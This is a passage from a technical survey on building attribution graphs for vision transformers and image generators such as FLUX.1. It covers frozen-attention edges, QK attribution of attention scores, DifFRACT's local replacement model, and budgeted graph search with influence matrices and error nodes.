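A single edge can combine many paths. Ameisen and colleagues expand the frozen backward pass into a sum over these paths. At each attention layer, a path either stays at its token along the residual stream or moves through one head to a token that attends to it. A step through a head multiplies the vector by that head's OV matrices and the attention weight, and a step along the residual stream leaves it unchanged. The edge sums over every path from the source to the target that does not pass through another MLP. Influence that does pass through an MLP appears in the graph as a chain of edges through other features.

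The number of paths grows fast. In ViT-B/16, with 12 heads and 197 tokens, the routes from one patch to a different one number:

| Attention layers between source and target | Routes in one edge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 28,392 |
| 3 | about 67 million |

With two attention layers, 24 of the routes use a head step in one layer and stay on the residual stream in the other. The remaining 28,368 use a head step in both layers, and most of these pass through a third token, which may be any other patch or [CLS]. The backward pass sums all the routes without listing them, which keeps the computation manageable. But because the routes are summed, we can't tell from an edge from the ear to the muzzle whether the muzzle attended to the ear directly.

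Image encoders have no causal mask, so even an edge between two features at the same patch may include information that passed through other positions. For example, attention can move information from the muzzle patch to [CLS] or a grass patch in one layer and back in the next. The plain dot product of the two features' vectors measures only the contribution that stayed at the patch.

An edge is easy to split by head when it crosses only one attention layer, because the formula for E already has one term per head. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply the target's encoder vector by the transpose of a head's OV matrix, which gives a vector they can compare directly with anything at the source token. They also treat heads as separate nodes in their graphs. Splitting an edge can show that heads partly cancel each other. If the three-patch example had a second head that gave the ear a weight of 0.4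 and carried the fur feature with a weight of −0.5, that head would contribute 3.0 × 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.60. The ear's edge would drop from 1.05 to 0.45, which is smaller in magnitude than either head's contribution.

For longer edges, one can rerun the backward pass with some paths blocked. Allowing only one head to pass gradients at a chosen layer gives the part of the edge that passes through that head. Setting the gradient to zero at one patch between two layers removes every route through that patch at that depth, so the edge drops by the amount the patch relayed. These amounts are exact because the frozen network is linear.

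The relayed part can easily be larger than the direct part. Suppose the muzzle attends to the grass with weight 0.1 and to the ear with weight 0.7, and one layer earlier the ear attended to the grass with weight 0.6. The weights along the relay multiply to 0.42, more than four times the weight of the direct step in the later layer. A researcher who checked only the muzzle's attention to the grass would miss the relay. Whether the relay also delivers more depends on how the OV matrices in both layers transform the vector.

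### DifFRACT's local replacement model

DifFRACT, by Mazur and colleagues (June 2026), is the most detailed application of this procedure to patch tokens, and it uses the image generator FLUX.1. Most of its experiments are on FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four denoising steps and runs the same network at each step. The network's 1,024 image positions are patches of a compressed version of a 512-by-512-pixel picture. Each graph covers one feature at one position in one denoising step, so no single graph covers a finished image.

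The network begins with 19 "double-stream" blocks. In these, image and text tokens have separate weights and MLPs and interact only in a joint attention layer, where every token can attend to all 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens. Another 38 blocks then process both kinds of token with shared weights. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one per stream for each of the first 16 blocks. The remaining blocks run unchanged and come after every possible target, so a graph can't show a feature's effects there.

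The timestep and the prompt also determine scales, shifts and gates that FLUX.1 applies around its attention and MLP layers. An ordinary vision transformer has none of these. They are constant within one step, so they only add a fixed multiplication to the edge formula, with each decoder vector multiplied by its MLP's gate before it enters the residual stream.

To build the local replacement model, Mazur and colleagues replace the normalization, attention and MLPs in each of the 16 blocks. The attention replacement also needs a small stored correction, because the original network computes attention with a fast routine that adds numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding.

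A single joint attention pattern covers text and image tokens, so a backward pass from an image patch finds edges to word tokens in the same way as it finds edges to other patches. For the prompt "a white stop sign", Mazur and colleagues traced a feature that is active on red regions of the image. Features on the words "stop sign" raised its preactivation more than features for the requested colour lowered it. The same reasoning applies to edges between patches and [CLS] in a vision transformer.

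Across 20 image-position targets, sources in the text stream carried 89.9% of the total absolute attribution at the first denoising step and 5.4% at the last. The share of edges that cross between text and image fell from 14.9% to 2.0%. The later steps therefore resemble an image encoder more closely, since nearly all the attribution comes from image tokens. However, the image share includes contributions from a patch's own earlier features as well as from other patches, so it doesn't measure how much information moved between patches.

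To check the local replacement model, Mazur and colleagues generated images from 512 prompts with the substitutions active at one denoising step and the original network at the others. They compared the final compressed images with the originals by cosine similarity, and repeated the test on two other generators at matching noise levels:

| Generator | Highest noise | About 0.75 | About 0.5 | About 0.25 |
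|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 0.9854 | 0.9982 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 0.9943 | 0.9996 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |
| SD3.5-medium | 0.9602 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |

In exact arithmetic, every entry would be 1. Mazur and colleagues attribute the gaps to rounding, because a tiny difference at the first step can grow as it passes through the remaining steps, while a difference at the last step has no later steps to enlarge it. An image encoder runs only once per image, so a correct implementation should give values close to those in the right-hand column.

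With all 32 transcoders in place at every step and no error terms, the similarity for FLUX.1[schnell] is 0.7839, which is a better measure of the transcoders themselves. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because this one alters all four steps and the other alters only one. Still, most of the similarity in the table comes from the stored errors and patterns.

### Why the model attends there

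*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes edge values from this method as exact, conditional on the attention patterns and normalization denominators. The condition matters when predicting the effect of removing a source. In the three-patch example, the ear's edge of 1.05 implies that removing the fur feature on the ear would lower the preactivation by 1.05. This is true in the frozen network, but in the original network, the fur on the ear may be part of the reason the muzzle attends to the ear. If removing it lowers the ear's weight from 0.7 to 0.4, the muzzle's weight on itself rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the grass's from 0.1 to 0.2, because the weights in a row must sum to one. The fur feature on the muzzle then contributes 2.0 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.60 instead of 0.40. The feature's total falls from 1.45 to 0.60, a drop of 0.85 rather than 1.05, and everything else that arrived from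 the three patches changes as well.

Freezing the normalization denominators causes a milder version of the same problem. If removing a source reduces the standard deviation of a patch's vector from 2.0 to 1.6, normalization makes everything else at that patch 25% larger, and this effect is not included in any edge.

More seriously, a feature can be essential and have no edge. For example, a feature on the ear patch might affect only an attention head's key, making the muzzle patch attend to the ear but adding nothing to what the head copies. Its contribution to the target is zero, so a graph that keeps only the largest contributions will drop it. Something similar may have happened in a language model that completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues hypothesise that it mainly affected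 where the model attended.

Mazur and colleagues accept the same limit for image patches and leave the causes of the attention weights to future work.

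## Explaining why one patch attends to another, and when that is needed

The frozen graph treats the muzzle's attention weight of 0.7 on the ear as fixed. To explain that weight, we need the scores that went into the softmax. Scores are easier to break down than weights because the query and the key are each a linear function of one token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) breaks down scores this way for a language model and calls the method QK attribution.

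### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Suppose we write the normalized vector at patch i as a sum of four parts:

$$x_i = \sum_a z_{a,i}\, v_a + p_i + b + e_i$$

Each active feature a contributes its vector v_a times its activation. The vector p_i depends on the patch's position, b is a constant that is the same at every patch, and e_i is the error that the features leave over. If we write both tokens like this and multiply out, the score becomes

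$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{c} z_{a,i}\, z_{c,j}\; v_a^\top M v_c \;+\; (\text{terms with position, bias or error on at least one side}), \qquad M = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt d}$$

The double sum pairs every feature on the query side (the receiving patch) with every feature on the key side (the source patch). With the normalization denominators frozen, the terms add up exactly to the score. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each token separately. For example, doubling a muzzle feature doubles its terms, and doubling an ear feature as well quadruples the term that contains both.

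The softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row:

$$\ln\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

A term with the constant b on the key side adds the same amount to every score in the row, so it has no effect on attention. A term with b on the query side makes a head attend more to certain keys, whatever the receiving token contains. Kamath and colleagues found heads with a general bias towards names.

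Transcoder features are awkward for this purpose because they don't describe what earlier attention layers brought to a patch from elsewhere. We could trace that information back through the frozen attention patterns, but the lists of contributing features get very long. In ViT-B/32 with 128 active features per token, the first six MLPs produce 38,400 feature activations across the 50 tokens. Any of these may have reached both the muzzle and the ear by the seventh attention layer, which makes up to 1.5 billion pairs for a single attention score. Kamath and colleagues instead trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so each token has its own much shorter list of features.

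### A feature that only attracts attention

In the three-patch example, the muzzle attends to itself, the ear and the grass with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The ear's score therefore exceeds the grass's by ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.946. Suppose 1.5 of this comes from one feature pair. The muzzle has a "snout" feature with an activation of 2.0, the ear has an "ear outline" feature with an activation of 1.5, and the weight between them is 0.5. The remaining 0.446 comes from other pairs and from position, bias and error terms. Suppose also that the head's output-value (OV) matrices map the ear-outline vector to zero, so the head copies none of it to the muzzle.

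Removing the ear-outline feature lowers the ear's score by 1.5 and leaves the other two scores alone:

| Patch | Score above grass | Weight | Score above grass, feature removed | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.693 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.44 |
| Ear | 1.946 | 0.70 | 0.446 | 0.34 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.22 |

The fur feature on the ear now contributes 3.0 × 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.51 to the "dog's face" target, down from 1.05. The fur feature on the muzzle contributes 2.0 × (0.44 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.64, up from 0.40. The total drops from 1.45 to about 1.15. The frozen graph predicts no change, because the ear-outline feature has no edge to the target.

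Real heads probably don't cleanly separate choosing where to attend from choosing what to copy, but they can use different features for each. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an output feature that fires when the previous word is an adjective. There, positional features determine where the head attends, while features for meaning determine what it copies.

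### Comparing frozen attention with live attention

The example suggests a test in which the network is run twice with the same source feature removed, once with every attention pattern held at its recorded values and once with the queries, keys and softmax recomputed. The difference between the two results is the effect that passes through the attention patterns, provided everything else is the same in both runs. If only the frozen run holds the normalization denominators fixed, the difference will also include the effect of changes in those denominators.

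For the fur feature on the ear, the previous section supposed that its removal changes the weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Together with the ear-outline feature, this gives:

| Feature removed from the ear | Change with attention frozen | Change with attention live | Effect through the patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear outline | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Fur | −1.05 | −0.85 | +0.20 |

Once the fur is gone from the ear, attention to the ear no longer helps this target, so moving attention to the muzzle raises it by 0.20. This increase doesn't mean that the fur's influence on attention was holding the target down. If we left the fur in place for copying and changed only the weights, the target would fall from 1.45 to 1.20, an effect of −0.25. Because the sign depends on whether the content is still there when the attention pattern changes, researchers should report which of the two effects they measured.

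Getting the −0.25 requires editing the feature only where a head computes its queries and keys, leaving the values untouched. Kamath and colleagues intervened in this way. They also found that they had to edit more than twice as many heads to get the same effect when the other heads ran live as when the other heads' attention patterns were frozen. They hypothesize that heads in later layers compensate by attending where they hadn't before. A small difference between the frozen and live runs therefore doesn't prove that attention patterns don't matter.

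In a deep network, we can make one layer or one head live at a time to find where the difference arises. Each test needs two extra runs per source feature, so it makes sense to test only the features that matter most to the explanation. But choosing them only from a list of the largest edges would miss the ear outline. We can instead remove all the features on one patch together, and test them separately only if the two runs disagree.

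### Adding attention scores to a graph

QK attribution explains a score in one head, so we still need to know which heads carried an edge. Kamath and colleagues call a head's share of an edge its head loading. In a transcoder graph, an edge across several layers sums over an enormous number of routes through heads. With sparse autoencoder features at every layer, each edge crosses only one attention layer, and the attention part of an edge from feature s at token j to feature t at token i is

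$$\sum_h z_s z_t \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_s\right) A^h_{ij}$$

Each term is one head's loading. It resembles the head term of a frozen transcoder edge, but it uses the target's decoder vector instead of the encoder vector and multiplies by the target's activation. The rest of the edge goes through the MLP or straight along the residual stream. A user of such a graph can select an edge, see which heads carried it, and open a ranked list of feature pairs for each of those heads at the edge's two tokens.

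Kamath and colleagues tried two other ways to limit each edge to one attention layer. Both represent the output of attention with learned features, and both accumulated errors from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. Residual-stream autoencoders avoided this problem, but they leave the original MLPs in the network, so edges through the MLPs are no longer linear and an attribution may hold only for the particular input.

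Their case studies are all on a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simplest, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The older attribution graph had a strong edge from "Sally" to the output, which shows little more than that the model copied the word. QK attribution showed that the heads carrying this edge matched key-side features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing those features from roughly 3–10% of all heads made the model predict generic aunt names instead.

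A question about the colour of bananas better shows what frozen edges can hide. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the decisive features received strong inputs from features on the word "banana", and the differences between those inputs didn't explain the different answers. But different heads carried the edges. One set of heads had higher scores when the colour fitted the fruit, and another set did when it didn't fit. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

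For a multiple-choice question, the key-side features marked the correct answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and injecting it into another option. They couldn't tell how the model had identified the correct answer, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

They note a limit of the method itself, which is that it explains scores, while the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The negative terms and the terms for competing tokens are available, but someone has to find the important ones by hand. In *HeadVis*, which presents a tool for examining heads over many texts, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) add that a head could implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" simply by scoring A higher. Studying one pair of tokens at a time would never reveal that rule.

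Explanations of single examples can also fail to generalise. One head that Luger and colleagues studied attends from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1. The feature pairs seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999, but the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### What images change

A standard vision transformer adds a position embedding to each patch token, so position appears among the terms in QK attribution. In the first attention layer, ignoring normalization, the position–position terms are the same for every image. If they dominate a head's scores, the head has a nearly fixed spatial pattern, and there is little image-specific behavior to explain. Many language models instead encode position by rotating queries and keys, which adds no position term to the residual stream for QK attribution to include. For models that rotate queries and keys, *Finding Interpretable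 Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) shows how to fold the rotation and any bias into the token vectors, so that one matrix per head still gives every score.

A photograph may contain a hundred patches of sky whose keys are almost the same. Each receives some attention, and together they can receive much of it. With only two other tokens, the ear's lead of 1.946 gave it a weight of 0.7. If the ear had the same lead over each of the 196 other tokens in ViT-B/16, its weight would be 7/(7 + 196), or 3.4%. A weight of 0.7 would require a lead of about 6.1.

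When many patches have similar keys, the effect of editing just one of them can also be misleading. Suppose the ear has a weight of 0.3 and each of a hundred sky patches has a weight of 0.005. Raising one sky patch's score by 1 lowers the ear's weight only to 0.297, but raising all hundred scores by 1 lowers it to 0.16. An analysis that edits one patch at a time would therefore find that no sky patch matters.

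This may be linked to how patch tokens develop in training. In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) argues that information about the whole image spreads through the patch tokens more than their local content justifies. Su replaces the softmax, which always gives every sky patch some weight, with entmax-1.5, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero.

**Competition.** A feature pair matters only to the extent that it raises one score more than the others. If a pair or group of pairs adds c_k to the score of each source k, its first-order effect on the weight of source j is

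$$\Delta A_{ij} \approx A_{ij}\left(c_j - \sum_k A_{ik}\, c_k\right)$$

The bracket subtracts the row's attention-weighted average, so a pair that adds 1.5 to every score has no effect. The ear-outline pair adds 1.5 to the ear's score alone, which gives an estimated loss of 0.7 × (1.5 − 1.05) = 0.315. The actual loss was 0.36, because removing 1.5 from a score is too large a change for a linear estimate to be accurate.

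Franco and colleagues deal with this by working directly on the softmax output. They use a singular value decomposition to split each head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, and treat each earlier component writing in one such direction as a candidate cause. They estimate each candidate's effect on the attention weight by averaging gradients along a path, then remove candidates in order of estimated effect until the weight falls below a threshold. On one task with the language model Gemma-2 2B, their graphs had 87 nodes on average, compared with 688 for an earlier version that used a linear stand-in for the softmax. The new version also defines candidates more narrowly, so the softmax change doesn't explain the whole reduction. The method needs no transcoders, so it would be fairly easy to try on an image encoder, but all the experiments are on text.

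If each token has 500 active features, one attention score has 250,000 feature pairs, and all the scores for one image have 90 billion. Joseph and colleagues found slightly more active features per token than this with autoencoders on CLIP's ViT-B/32. Nobody needs all the pairs, and head loadings limit the work to the heads and patches behind a few edges. Splitting only the key side into features at first also reduces the work. Multiplying the muzzle's complete query by each feature on the ear gives 500 terms, and one can then split only the largest of them by query feature.

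A ranked list may still be hard to interpret, because the features active at a patch may not match anything visible there. Luger and colleagues found that a head attended to the word "a" in a text about Zambia because an earlier head had written features for Zambia at that word. When they replaced "Ivory Coast", the phrase that attended to "a", with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. In a vision transformer, an earlier head could similarly write an ear feature onto a patch of grass. A later head would then attend to the grass for a reason that no crop of the image could show.

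### Query-key studies of vision transformers

As of October 2026, no published transcoder graph for an image encoder seems to include QK attributions. Ding and colleagues average each feature's activation over all patches when they build a circuit, so their edges don't refer to particular pairs of patches. Yang and colleagues trace only the language part of their model, and they freeze the attention patterns.

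In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) tested the common idea that patches mainly attend to patches like themselves. They applied a singular value decomposition to W_QᵀW_K, which gives pairs of directions such that a query along one direction of a pair produces a high score with a key along the other. In many models, especially those trained for classification, early layers attended more to similar tokens, while attention to dissimilar tokens increased in late layers. Dissimilar tokens can supply context, as when a muzzle patch attends to an ear.

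A pair of directions doesn't come with a label, and it might reflect position as easily as content. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, separate the two by averaging over 5,000 ImageNet images. They write each patch token as

$$x^{(p)} = \mu_1 + \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} + \mu_{\text{content}}^{(p)}$$

The first part is the average over all images and positions. The positional part is the average at position p minus that overall average, and the content part is whatever remains. The analysis then measures how much of the squared size of the scores comes from each combination of parts. In both a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model, content–content terms were the largest, followed by content–position terms, in which the score depends on what one patch contains and where the other one is. Content–position terms had a larger share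 in DINOv2 than in the supervised model. Individual heads tended to specialise in one kind of term.

This is evidence that freezing attention patterns loses something in image encoders. Content dominates the attention scores, so the patterns depend on the image and may change when we remove a feature. If position dominated, the patterns would be much the same for every image.

But the measure counts scores before the softmax. Content that all the patches of an image share adds equally to every score in a row, so it raises the content–content share without affecting attention. The "content" part also combines everything that varies between images, from fur to lighting, so it doesn't identify which feature made the muzzle patch attend to the ear patch. The averages could still help with QK attribution by supplying the constant b and the position term p_i at any depth, including deep layers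 where MLPs have transformed the original position embedding.

### Finding a query-key feature by contrast

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid sparse autoencoders altogether. One chooses a property, collects queries q, and pairs each with a key k that matches it in that property and another that doesn't, with everything else held equal. The method then takes a difference of averages:

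$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Anything that contributes equally to matching and non-matching keys cancels in ΔC. A singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions that carry the property in query space and in key space. The number of directions needed to account for 99% of ΔC's squared Frobenius norm estimates how many dimensions the property takes up.

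In a toy task with two known properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions to represent the properties separately. Swapping both sets of coordinates between two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other. When the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, their directions overlapped and the estimates became wrong.

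The language-model results are less complete. Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B that attend to the list items in a requested category, such as fruits. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping the five coordinates between tokens moved much more attention than swapping five random ones, but not all of it, so these heads also use other information. The same directions can be used to split an attention score into a part for each property and a remainder. If two properties share directions, the split depends on which property is removed first.

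For an image encoder, one could compare keys from the same object as the query with keys from other objects at the same distance from the query. Lee and colleagues mention related work from 2025 in which Li, Salehi and colleagues used learned bilinear probes to study how vision models bind together the tokens of one object. Holding everything else equal would be harder with photographs than with lists of words, because neighbouring patches of an object also tend to share colour, texture and lighting. The method can only reveal a property that someone has thought to test, whereas QK attribution can reveal unexpected pairs.

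### Learned replacements for attention

One could also replace attention with sparse components, as transcoders replace the MLPs. Luger and colleagues compare three such designs in *HeadVis*. Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs describe what arrived at a token, multi-token transcoders move their features with mixtures of the original model's attention patterns, and Low-Rank Sparse Attention learns its own query-key computations. Only the last could explain an attention pattern by itself, but its query-key part remains complicated. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a wide replacement layer with many simple heads, but ran into training problems they couldn't solve. They also tried to rebuild attention patterns from one-dimensional query-key features, but couldn't match the patterns closely with a reasonably small number of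 active features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains a GPT-2 model further to make its attention sparse. Its attribution graphs still freeze attention, but they leave fewer connections to explain.

### Choosing between frozen attention and QK attribution

| | Frozen attention | QK attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What content reached the target, and from which patch? | Why did this head score one patch above another? |
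| Cost | One backward pass per target, plus a transcoder for each layer | A list of feature pairs for each chosen head and patch pair, plus (in the method of Kamath and colleagues) an autoencoder for each layer |
| What adds up exactly | Contributions to the preactivation, while patterns and denominators stay fixed | Terms of the score before the softmax, while denominators stay fixed |
| Main gap | Features that only direct attention | Competition between patches, and what the head copies |

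Frozen attention is enough when the question is about content, for example whether the "dog's face" feature received fur information from the ear or from the background. It is also enough for a head whose pattern hardly varies between images. QK attribution makes sense when one of these signs appears:

- The main edge only restates the result. If a "dog's ear" feature on the muzzle gets nearly all its input from a "dog's ear" feature on the ear, the graph has found the copying but not the choice of patch.
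- Two images give a target similar source features but different values, and different heads carry the edges, as in the banana example.
- Removing a feature changes the target by much more or much less than its edge predicts, and the gap closes when attention is frozen.
- A patch clearly matters when one covers or edits it, yet has almost no edges to the target.

In the last case, the relevant features are on the key side of heads that attend to the patch. For an image encoder, starting with the frozen and live runs takes the least work, since they need no new dictionaries. If making a single head live accounts for most of the gap, it may be enough to explain one row of scores in that head.

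## Building the graph when a feature can occur at hundreds of patches

With frozen attention, each edge takes little compute, but the number of edges stays the same. A node in the graph is one feature at one token, so a "fur" feature that is active at sixty patches produces sixty nodes, each with its own incoming edges.

### Counting nodes and edges

The Top-k transcoders of Chatzoudis and colleagues activate up to 128 features per token in each layer. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so the graph can have up to 25,216 feature nodes per layer and 302,592 across the model's 12 layers.

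Edges can't connect two features in the same layer, because both take their input before either writes its output. A node can contribute to any node in a later layer, because at least one unmasked attention layer lies between them. Twelve layers make 66 pairs, so with 25,216 nodes per layer, the number of possible edges is 66 × 25,216², or about 42 billion.

| Model and image size | Tokens | Feature nodes, at most | Possible edges between layers |
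|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 224 × 224 | 50 | 76,800 | 2.7 billion |
| ViT-B/16, 224 × 224 | 197 | 302,592 | 42 billion |
| ViT-B/16, 384 × 384 | 577 | 886,272 | 360 billion |

Storing the middle row's edges at four bytes each would take 168 gigabytes for a single image. Error nodes add little to the graph's size because there is only one per token and layer, or 2,364 in ViT-B/16.

Language models have a similar number of active features per token (Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred), but many of the example prompts in that work are shorter than ten words. A language model's causal mask also rules out edges from later tokens, but a mask would only cut the 42 billion edges to 21 billion, so most of the difference comes from the number of tokens.

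Chatzoudis and colleagues suspect that smaller patches are easier for a transcoder to reconstruct, but they also enlarge the graph. ViT-B/16 has 3.9 times as many nodes as ViT-B/32 and 15.5 times as many edges. A smaller k could offset this, since simpler tokens might need fewer active features. To match ViT-B/32's 76,800 nodes, ViT-B/16 would need a k of about 32. Chatzoudis and colleagues used 128 for both models, so we don't know how much of ViT-B/16's better reconstruction would remain at the smaller k.

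Cross-layer transcoders reduce the number of copies of a feature across layers, but not across patches. Ding and colleagues remove the copies across patches by averaging over the patches, but this also removes the information about which patch affected which.

### Searching backwards from the target

A complete graph requires one backward pass for every active feature. For a target in the last layer of ViT-B/16, that means up to 277,376 passes after the first. FLUX.1, the image generator studied in DifFRACT, would need even more. Its image transcoders average between 82 and 605 active features per token, so a target in the last layer studied has more than a million active image features below it. Mazur and colleagues estimate that finding just the inputs of the target's direct sources would take on the order of 10,000 passes.

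They therefore search from the target with a fixed budget. A feature counts as discovered when it is the source of an edge already found, and as expanded when a backward pass has found its own incoming edges. The search goes as follows:

1. Run one backward pass from the target to find all its direct sources.
2. Discard any contribution smaller than 0.001 in absolute value, and any source feature whose activation is not above 0.001. Add the remaining sources to the discovered set.
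3. Score each discovered but unexpanded feature by its estimated influence on the target.
4. Expand the 50 features with the highest scores, one backward pass each, applying the same cut-offs. Add any new sources to the discovered set.
5. Recompute the scores and repeat from step 4 until the search has used 1,000 backward passes or has no features left to expand.

A full search therefore has about twenty rounds. Error and input nodes have no incoming edges, so the search never expands them. The search keeps each patch separate, and the copies of a feature are merged only after it ends.

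Repeated patches could waste passes on copies of the same feature. If a sky feature is active on a hundred patches and all the copies score about equally, they could take up two whole rounds. This doesn't seem to have happened much in DifFRACT. For image targets, the median graph had 900 nodes after merging, and at most about 60 of them can be error or input nodes. That leaves at least about 840 different features, so at most about 160 of the 1,000 passes went to additional copies. An image encoder may waste more passes, because some of FLUX.1's features are on word tokens, which repeat less than patches of sky.

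The cut-off of 0.001 doesn't transfer well between models because it is an absolute number. Mazur and colleagues kept it for SD3.5-medium, another generator, whose features are about ten times weaker than those of FLUX.1[dev]. In SD3.5-medium, the remaining contributions were off by a median of 42.6% from the quantity they were meant to explain. For an image encoder, setting the cut-off as a fraction of each target's preactivation would probably make more sense.

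### The influence matrix

Ranking features by their direct edge to the target would miss a feature that acts mainly through others. The search needs a number that covers indirect routes as well. First, turn each edge into a share by dividing its absolute value by the total absolute value of all edges into the same node:

$$S_{uv} = \frac{|E_{u\to v}|}{\sum_{u'} |E_{u'\to v}|}$$

The entry in row u and column v is the share of v's input that comes from u. (The usual letter for this matrix is A, which would clash with the attention pattern.) The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. S contains all paths of one step, S² adds up all paths of two steps, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum over every length:

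$$B = S + S^2 + S^3 + \dots = (I - S)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after a few terms because every edge leads to a later layer. In a 12-layer model, no path between features has more than 11 steps.

Take three nodes: a "fur" feature on the ear patch, a "dog's ear" feature on the muzzle patch one layer later, and the target, "dog's face", on the muzzle patch a layer after that. The fur feature contributes 0.8 to "dog's ear" and −0.5 to the target, and "dog's ear" contributes 1.5 to the target. There are no other edges. The absolute inputs to the target total 2.0, so the fur feature's share is 0.25 and the share of "dog's ear" is 0.75. All the input to "dog's ear" comes from the fur feature, a share of 1. With the nodes in the order fur, ear, face:

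$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last column of B gives each node's influence on the target. It is 1.00 for the fur feature (0.25 directly and 0.75 through "dog's ear") and 0.75 for "dog's ear". The fur feature ranks first even though its direct edge to the target is a third as large as the edge from "dog's ear".

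Influence has no sign. The fur feature lowers the target through its direct edge and raises it through its indirect route, but the matrix adds the magnitudes of the two effects. A high influence shows that a node is worth expanding, but the signed edges are needed to see whether it raises or lowers the target.

During the search, Mazur and colleagues compute this matrix only for the expanded nodes, so it never has more than 1,000 rows. To score an unexpanded feature v, they take its edges into expanded nodes and weight each one by the receiving node's influence on the target:

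$$\sigma(v) = \sum_{u\ \text{expanded}} |E_{v\to u}| \cdot \mathrm{reach}(u)$$

Here reach(u) is u's entry in the target's column of B, and is 1 for the target itself. Suppose the search has expanded the last two nodes of the example and the fur feature, and now finds a "whisker" feature with edges of 0.4 to "dog's ear" and 0.2 to the target. Its score is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.50.

This score uses the raw size of the new edge instead of its share of the receiving feature's total input. An edge of 0.4 scores the same whether that total is 0.8 or 80, although it matters much less in the second case. The search therefore tends to favour the sources of strongly active features.

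Some evidence supports choosing nodes by influence, though it comes from a language model. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

### Two kinds of error node

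When the budget runs out, the graph contains many features that the search found but did not expand. We know what they contribute to expanded nodes but not what caused them. Deleting them would omit their contributions from the sums, so Mazur and colleagues combine them into truncation-error nodes, one for each layer and token. In FLUX.1, image and text tokens have separate truncation-error nodes.

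Suppose three unexpanded layer-3 features on the ear patch contribute 0.05, 0.03 and −0.02 to "dog's face". The truncation-error node for that layer and patch gets a single edge of 0.06 to "dog's face". It also gets an edge to each other expanded node that these features contribute to. The total contribution to each expanded node stays the same, except that Mazur and colleagues drop any truncation-error edge below 0.001. Since the sum is signed, contributions of 0.05 and −0.05 from the same layer and patch would cancel and not appear in the graph.

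A reconstruction error, the kind of error node in earlier sections, looks the same in a finished graph, but the two call for different repairs:

| | Truncation error | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Active features that the search didn't expand | The part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce |
| What a large one suggests | The budget was too small | The transcoder is poor at this layer and token |
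| What helps | More backward passes | A better transcoder |

The features inside a truncation error still have activations and labels, so a researcher can look them up or expand a few by hand. They can't do this with a reconstruction error, which is just a vector. A researcher who treats both as one category might retrain a transcoder when a longer search would have been enough.

Rerunning the search with a larger budget is a simple way to tell truncation errors from reconstruction errors. Edges from truncation errors into the target should change as the search expands more of the features inside those errors, but edges from reconstruction errors into the target can't, because the first backward pass fixed them.

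Mazur and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error nodes separately, but their own summary figures combine them. In their finished graphs for image targets, the two kinds together account for about 30% of the quantity to be explained. Readers can't tell from that number alone whether the budget or the transcoders are the main problem.

### What a graph costs

Building one graph for FLUX.1[schnell] took 30 to 60 minutes on an H100, a data-centre GPU, with a median of 40. This includes the test runs that check the graph against the original model. On the older A100, the average was 46 minutes for FLUX.1[dev] and 23 for SD3.5-medium, whose token vectors are half as wide. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs for their case studies, or about 100 GPU-hours at 40 minutes each.

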